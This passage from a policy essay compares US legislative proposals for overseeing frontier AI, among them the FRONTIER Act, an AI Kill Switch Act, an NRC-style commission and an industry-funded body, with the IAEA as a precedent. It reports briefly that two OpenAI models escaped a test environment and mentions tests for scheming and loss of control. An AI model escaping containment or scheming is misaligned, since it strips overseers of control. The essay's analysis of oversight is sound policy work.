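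Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it will unlock AI's opportunities "while managing it safely", giving it a dual mandate at the highest level of government. The prime minister has to weigh those two aims somewhere, and a committee at least brings together the ministers responsible for each. The institute will also publish details of proposed international standards for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

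### The atomic bargain

The IAEA's founders deliberately gave it both missions. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and it opened in 1957. Under its statute, it must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Countries without nuclear weapons would get training, equipment and material for peaceful uses, and in return let inspectors check that they were not making bombs.

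The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended the exchange to all members without nuclear weapons. They must accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. If inspectors find that a country has broken its commitments, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can cut its assistance and report it to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in 2006 and suspended or limited 22 of its aid projects in 2007.

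At the IAEA, unlike at the AEC, promotion gives governments a reason to accept inspections. Few governments in the 1950s would have admitted foreign inspectors without getting something in return. Promotion and inspection still compete for money, and poorer members have often resisted larger inspection budgets unless aid grew too.

The bargain has a mixed record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Alliances and American security guarantees deserve some of the credit. In 1991, however, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites, the only places the bargain allowed them to look. Two studies that Law and Ho (2023) cite in *Can a dual mandate be a model* also suggest that the aid itself contributed to the spread of weapons programmes. Matthew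 Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start such programmes, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found the same for IAEA aid related to making nuclear fuel. Some of those governments may have sought the aid because they already wanted a bomb.

Law and Ho asked whether a dual mandate of this kind could suit the global governance of AI. The answer depends partly on what an international body could offer. An offer of advanced models and computing power in return for data centre inspections would mean little to a country that could buy access to the same models from a company or download slightly weaker ones free. In the 1950s governments controlled nearly all nuclear technology, so they could withhold it. To do the same, an AI body would need the cooperation of private companies, or of the few countries that control the supply of advanced chips.

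The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich is wary of the comparison for other reasons. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich argues that Eisenhower's plan was also meant to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and to shape the world order. Röhrlich also argues that the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear power, which people sometimes say is clear in a way that AI's is not, was itself a product of long negotiation, and that countries adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. On this view, AI's blurry boundaries do not rule out a similar bargain, but reaching one might take a long time, as it took more than a decade after 1945 to create the IAEA.

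Preventing accidents is a separate job, in which the IAEA has weaker powers. Its safety standards are mostly advice. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires regulators to be effectively separate from promoters. The convention is binding, but its members enforce it only by reviewing one another's reports every three years. Japan had already joined the convention when it created NISA inside the industry ministry in 2001. In 2007 an IAEA team reviewed the arrangement and judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy office, suggesting only that Japan make this clearer in law. Five years later the Diet's inquiry reached the opposite conclusion, after obtaining the documents that NISA did not want to hand over.

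## Comparing the structures proposed for AI

Japan took its nuclear regulator out of the industry ministry only after an accident. American legislators have not decided where to put oversight of frontier AI. Some have introduced bills that would give it to the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, while others want a body outside the departments. None of the federal bills has become law, and any that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, would have to be reintroduced.

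### Keeping the testers in Commerce

The smallest change would write CAISI into law and keep it inside NIST. A 22 June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would give the Commerce secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation there. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 would have the secretary appoint the center's director, and legislators have also proposed a study of whether to move the center.

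A statute would stop a secretary from closing the center with an announcement, but it would give less protection to the people who run it. A director appointed by the secretary could lose the job as quickly as Collin Burns did. NIST is a standards agency with no power to regulate, so the center would probably still depend on companies' consent.

Congress could instead require the tests without giving the testers a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release, but the developer may ship it if CAISI misses a deadline. The institute points out that the requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with releases. If five developers each released a model every two months and CAISI could test one model a month, three of every five models would ship untested,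 and no official would have decided that they were safe. Export licensing also goes ahead without a reviewer who misses a deadline.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much larger discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and authorise $100 million a year for it, more than six times its 2026 budget. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors licensed by CAISI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but opposes passing it as written.

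Bullock objects that the auditors would have little effect. CAISI could penalise a developer that hired no auditor or withheld records, but a developer that hired one and shared its records might not have to act on the auditor's advice. Bullock also objects that the scheme depends on Commerce wanting it to work, and Secretary Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety.

Bullock's main objection concerns the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier models, and state officials do not answer to the president. The draft is meant to keep some of that protection. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan,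 explains that state attorneys general could see companies' non-public reports and share enforcement with the federal government, so that Washington "isn't a single point of failure". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's own reporting and audit rules would also expire after three years.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of the draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary of Commerce for AI Security, without a Senate vote, to run the scheme.

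The strictest rules apply to companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each must hire a verifier licensed by the under secretary. The verifier reports to the under secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company cannot soften the report before officials see it. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

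Under the bill, the verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This is essentially the earlier comparison of *pH* with (1 − *p*)*B*. The standard answers the complaint that safety regulators count forgone benefits as zero, but both the benefits and the risk are then assessed by a firm that the developer pays. Developers also pay their auditors in Illinois, and Bullock warns that auditors there will compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

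The bill partly addresses that by requiring the under secretary to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But people harmed by a model could sue the verifier that assessed it only for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier could lose its licence but would not have to pay them damages.

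Only the Commerce secretary can stop a model. The secretary may suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The secretary must consult the under secretary but does not need their agreement.

An order goes through two stages:

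1. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The secretary can issue it on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the secretary or an officer of the secretary's choosing must decide within 30 days.
2. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on new findings. Only at this stage can a company go to court, apart from constitutional claims.

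A company might therefore wait about six weeks before a judge looked at an order. It would still have more protection than Anthropic had in June, when Commerce sent a private letter. The secretary would have to give reasons, send the order to Congress within three days and publish any final order. The bill would also make this procedure the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June restriction, because the government's stated concern was that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence.

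Critics doubted that the office would be effective. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an unprepared, underpowered body with fewer resources than CAISI would have had under the June draft. The fees the bill imposes on developers need to cover only the cost of registering them. The same essay notes that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold that brings a model under the law but could not lower it, so the law will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing power. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects to overriding state safeguards and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The June draft had protected whistleblowers, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, but under the July bill an employee could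 be fired for reporting an incident to the under secretary.

Trahan's revision of 19 November addresses several of these complaints. It would create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed official, assign evaluators to developers, and add a power to order corrections. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, on the Bureau of AI's site about managing AI risk, also lists penalties for near misses, wider incident reporting and a federal minimum for state laws.

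Assigning evaluators prevents a developer from choosing a lenient one. Corrective orders would fill the largest gap in the July text, under which a company must describe its response to a verifier's advice but need not follow the advice. Senate confirmation makes the appointment harder and more public, but the official would remain as easy to dismiss as any other.

### Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies

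A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put AI testing in the Energy Department. The department would have 90 days to start evaluations, some of them classified, for dangers that include loss of control, "scheming behavior" and use by foreign adversaries (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Developers could not release the largest models without taking part, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. That rule requires only participation and does not let the department block a model that does badly in the tests. The department would use the results to recommend standards, licensing requirements and a structure for oversight, according to the text on congress.wiki.

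Choosing the permanent structure after the tests would let officials first learn more about what they were regulating. But the Energy Department would make the choice, and it has an interest in the outcome because it does business with AI companies and wants AI for its own laboratories.

Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Department would have the opposite combination, with the power to stop models but few people to judge them. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the bill in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models. Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers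 introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Homeland Security has little reason to promote AI sales, but it would probably depend on other agencies' tests because its own cyber agency is short of staff.

The intelligence agencies already have a role, since the NSA's director decides which models the June executive order covers. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) suggest a more limited one. A small group with security clearances would pass on what the agencies know about threats so that evaluators could improve their tests, but the government would not write the tests. Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer, which gives the suggestion some credibility. The essay also recommends rules from the first day on what evaluators may publish, what only the company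 sees and what is classified, because officials tend to classify more and more without set limits.

The SAFE AI Act, which Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November, may adopt any of these structures. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could go further than the federal rules. The announcement does not say which agency would hold the emergency authority, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

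### Bodies outside the departments

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and ControlAI, a campaign group, favour an independent commission modelled on the NRC. It would neither promote exports nor hold contracts with the companies it reviewed. If it licensed models as the NRC licenses reactors, developers would need its approval before releasing a covered model. But the president could now probably remove its members at will, as at the NRC.

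On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different structure, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, then mandatory for release in the United States once the process had proved effective. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped to develop.

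Because industry would fund the body, no president or congressional committee could put pressure on it by withholding money. The body could also pay enough to hire people who now work for AI companies. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the model could be reasonable but compare its funding to that of credit rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because they were paid by the firms whose securities they rated. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest by having more public governors than industry ones. Critics still worry that the public governors develop ties to the industry over time.

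The essay's other objections apply to almost any evaluator. Companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. A body that sees every company's unreleased models would become a prime target for foreign spies. The science of evaluation is also immature, so the essay calls for only provisional confidence in early results.

One proposal would divide the work of safety review by who pays for it. Money from outside the industry would fund the standards, which define what counts as safe. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service, such as the RAND research institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, would run the evaluations. Each company would commit to providing both money and access for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. The Federation of American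 Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a related proposal for a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and arrange their funding, so that companies no longer pick their own.

Another risk of industry control is that large companies may favor strict rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. An industry body could then be both too lenient about the dangers and too harsh on newcomers.

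In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have reserved seats for particular interests on a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have approved state rules on which models the law covered. The governor would have appointed five members, including one from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. The governor's appointees together would have had a majority, while the industry member would have had only one vote. The board would have had no say over individual releases, and only the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene.

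Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In November 2026, near the end of Newsom's term, the state published recommendations that went further in one respect by including a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Bureau of AI objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence would be enough.

### A court as the gatekeeper

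Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that leaked in October 2026. Under it, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary issue an order first and defend it later. The two bills therefore differ mostly over who bears the burden of delay, since a disputed model can stay on the market under Anthropic's bill but not under the FRONTIER Act.

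A company that had just spent weeks under an unexplained restriction had good reason to want a judge to decide. The public might want that too, because federal judges serve for life. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, that makes them some of the few federal decision-makers whom a president clearly cannot dismiss over an unwelcome ruling. But a judge cannot start a case, and an administration that wanted a model on the market would not bring one.

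### The proposals against the five controls

In the table, "open" means that a proposal's public description does not settle the point. The president can replace nearly every executive official listed, so the second column gives the next authority after the president.

| Proposal | Who can say no? | Who can overrule? | Who appoints and removes? | Who sets the budget? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
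| CAISI in law, within NIST | Nobody | Not applicable | Commerce secretary | Congress | Commerce |
| Great American AI Act | Nobody, clearly | Commerce secretary | Commerce | Congress; developers pay auditors | Developers; state attorneys general see more |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Commerce secretary | Courts, after a final order | Commerce secretary; developers choose verifiers | Congress; developers pay verifiers | Developers and the secretary, with redactions |
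| FRONTIER Act, November | Commerce, also by corrective order | Open | President, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Broadly as in July |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Energy, if a developer refuses testing | Energy secretary | Energy secretary | Congress | Energy |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Open | President, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Open |
| SAFE AI Act outline | A federal agency, in an emergency | Open | Open | Open | Open |
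| Independent commission | Commissioners | Courts | President, with the Senate's consent | Congress, perhaps through fees | The commission |
| Industry-funded body | The body, once testing is compulsory | SEC | Its board | Industry | Open |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | A higher court | Judges serve for life | Congress | The court, unless it seals the file |
| California's 2024 board | A state court | A higher court | Governor and legislative leaders | State legislature | Developers, with redactions |

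The court looks strongest on appointments. Publication is the least settled area, even after the halt to CAISI's reports in June. The July FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce secretary more controls than any other proposal does, and it is the only one that spells out a full procedure for stopping a model. A bill that grants a real veto has to say who holds it, so a bill without one can make its reviewer look more independent than it is.

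### Ten days before a release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 20 March. On 10 March a tester finds that the model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, but the company disagrees.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company pays a verifier to do the testing. If the verifier judges the risk imminent, it must refer the matter to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. That leaves the secretary a week to issue a provisional order before the 20th, which the secretary can do without a full technical assessment. The under secretary, who knows the most about such tests, cannot issue or stop an order.

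The secretary can also do nothing, because the bill does not require an answer to a referral. (The energy secretary does have a duty to reply at the weapons sites.) Congress hears only about orders that the secretary issues. State attorneys general who have signed up also receive the referral and could object publicly. They cannot block the release, because the law requires the company only to describe its response to the verifier, not to remove the danger.

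If the verifier calls the risk serious but not imminent, it has up to seven days to send a supplementary report. The company then has up to seven days to reply, and the verifier has seven more to judge the reply. The exchange could end on 31 March, eleven days after the release and too late for the verifier's judgment to affect it. The bill does not require the company to publish the supplementary report, so the public might not learn of the problem until the next six-monthly assessment.

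Anthropic's draft adds a step, because government lawyers have to convince a judge after the tester has convinced an official. Nobody can overrule the official if they decline to sue. Under ordinary federal procedure a judge can issue a temporary order within days, and the order lasts two weeks and can be renewed once, so ten days might be enough if the officials move at once. The judge has no technical staff and would hear the company's experts dispute the finding, though an appeals court can overrule the judge's decision. Court files are usually public, so outsiders would probably learn that the government had objected, but the judge would surely seal the details about the pathogen.

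Under a licensing commission, the release can't go ahead on 20 March unless the commissioners vote for it. The tester's report goes to the commission's staff, and the company has to persuade a majority of commissioners that the report is mistaken. A promoter in the White House could still dismiss commissioners, but would have to do it openly and leave enough of them for a quorum. If the commission followed the NRC's practice, the staff's objection would stay in the file, and the public could usually read it.

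Of the proposed structures, the commission handles true warnings best but false alarms worst. With two of its five seats empty, any one commissioner could hold up a decision indefinitely, as at the NRC. A company facing a false alarm would rather deal with the Commerce secretary, whose provisional order expires after 45 days.

A short pause needs much less evidence than a permanent ban. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 50, the threshold for blocking a model permanently was about a 2% probability of harm. If the benefit is spread evenly over a year, a 45-day pause loses about an eighth of it, or 0.12. Pausing is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.12/(0.12 + 50), or roughly 0.25%, as long as 45 days is enough to find out who is right. An official who has to find an imminent catastrophic risk before acting may well wait for a higher probability than that.

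### Near the promoters or away from them

People who want to keep testers near promotional officials cite expertise, access and trust, and expertise is their strongest argument. Bullock argues that a government cannot build technical and regulatory skill in days or even months, and may need it soon. Commerce has written complicated rules for decades and the Energy Department has classified laboratories, while a new commission would start with neither advantage. The aides who advised Senator Anderson against a separate nuclear regulator in 1957 also worried about recruitment. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers. At that scale, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a market of private assessors, and an office as small as CAISI would not be hard to move.

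Access matters most while testing is voluntary, because companies give it more readily to an office they like. The argument is much weaker once Congress compels access. The FRONTIER Act entitles verifiers to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models that a company uses only internally. Goodwill would still matter, since the Energy Department withholds material from the safety board at the weapons sites even though the board has a legal right to "unfettered" access.

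Which structure earns the most trust depends on whose trust the government needs. Companies may prefer a tester in Commerce or one they fund themselves. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups urged Senate leaders to have the government set binding standards, arguing that AI companies cannot be trusted to write them. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. An evaluation that only the companies trust would do little to help them sell abroad.

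Some of the pressure on testers comes from outside their host department. The White House reportedly removed Burns, and placing the testers in another department might not have prevented that. The host matters more for small decisions that never reach the White House, such as who attends a meeting, when a report is cleared, and which office loses staff when money is short. In Commerce, the official who makes these decisions is also responsible for chip sales and for American companies' share of the world market.

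Congress can delay deciding where to house the new office more easily than it can delay hiring staff. When it split the AEC, the regulatory staff moved to the new commission and carried on with much the same work, so a capable office that starts in Commerce could move later. States might find it harder to recover what they give up in the meantime. The June draft would have overridden their laws for three years, but the July FRONTIER Act sets no end date, so it would keep overriding them even if the new office never hired anyone.
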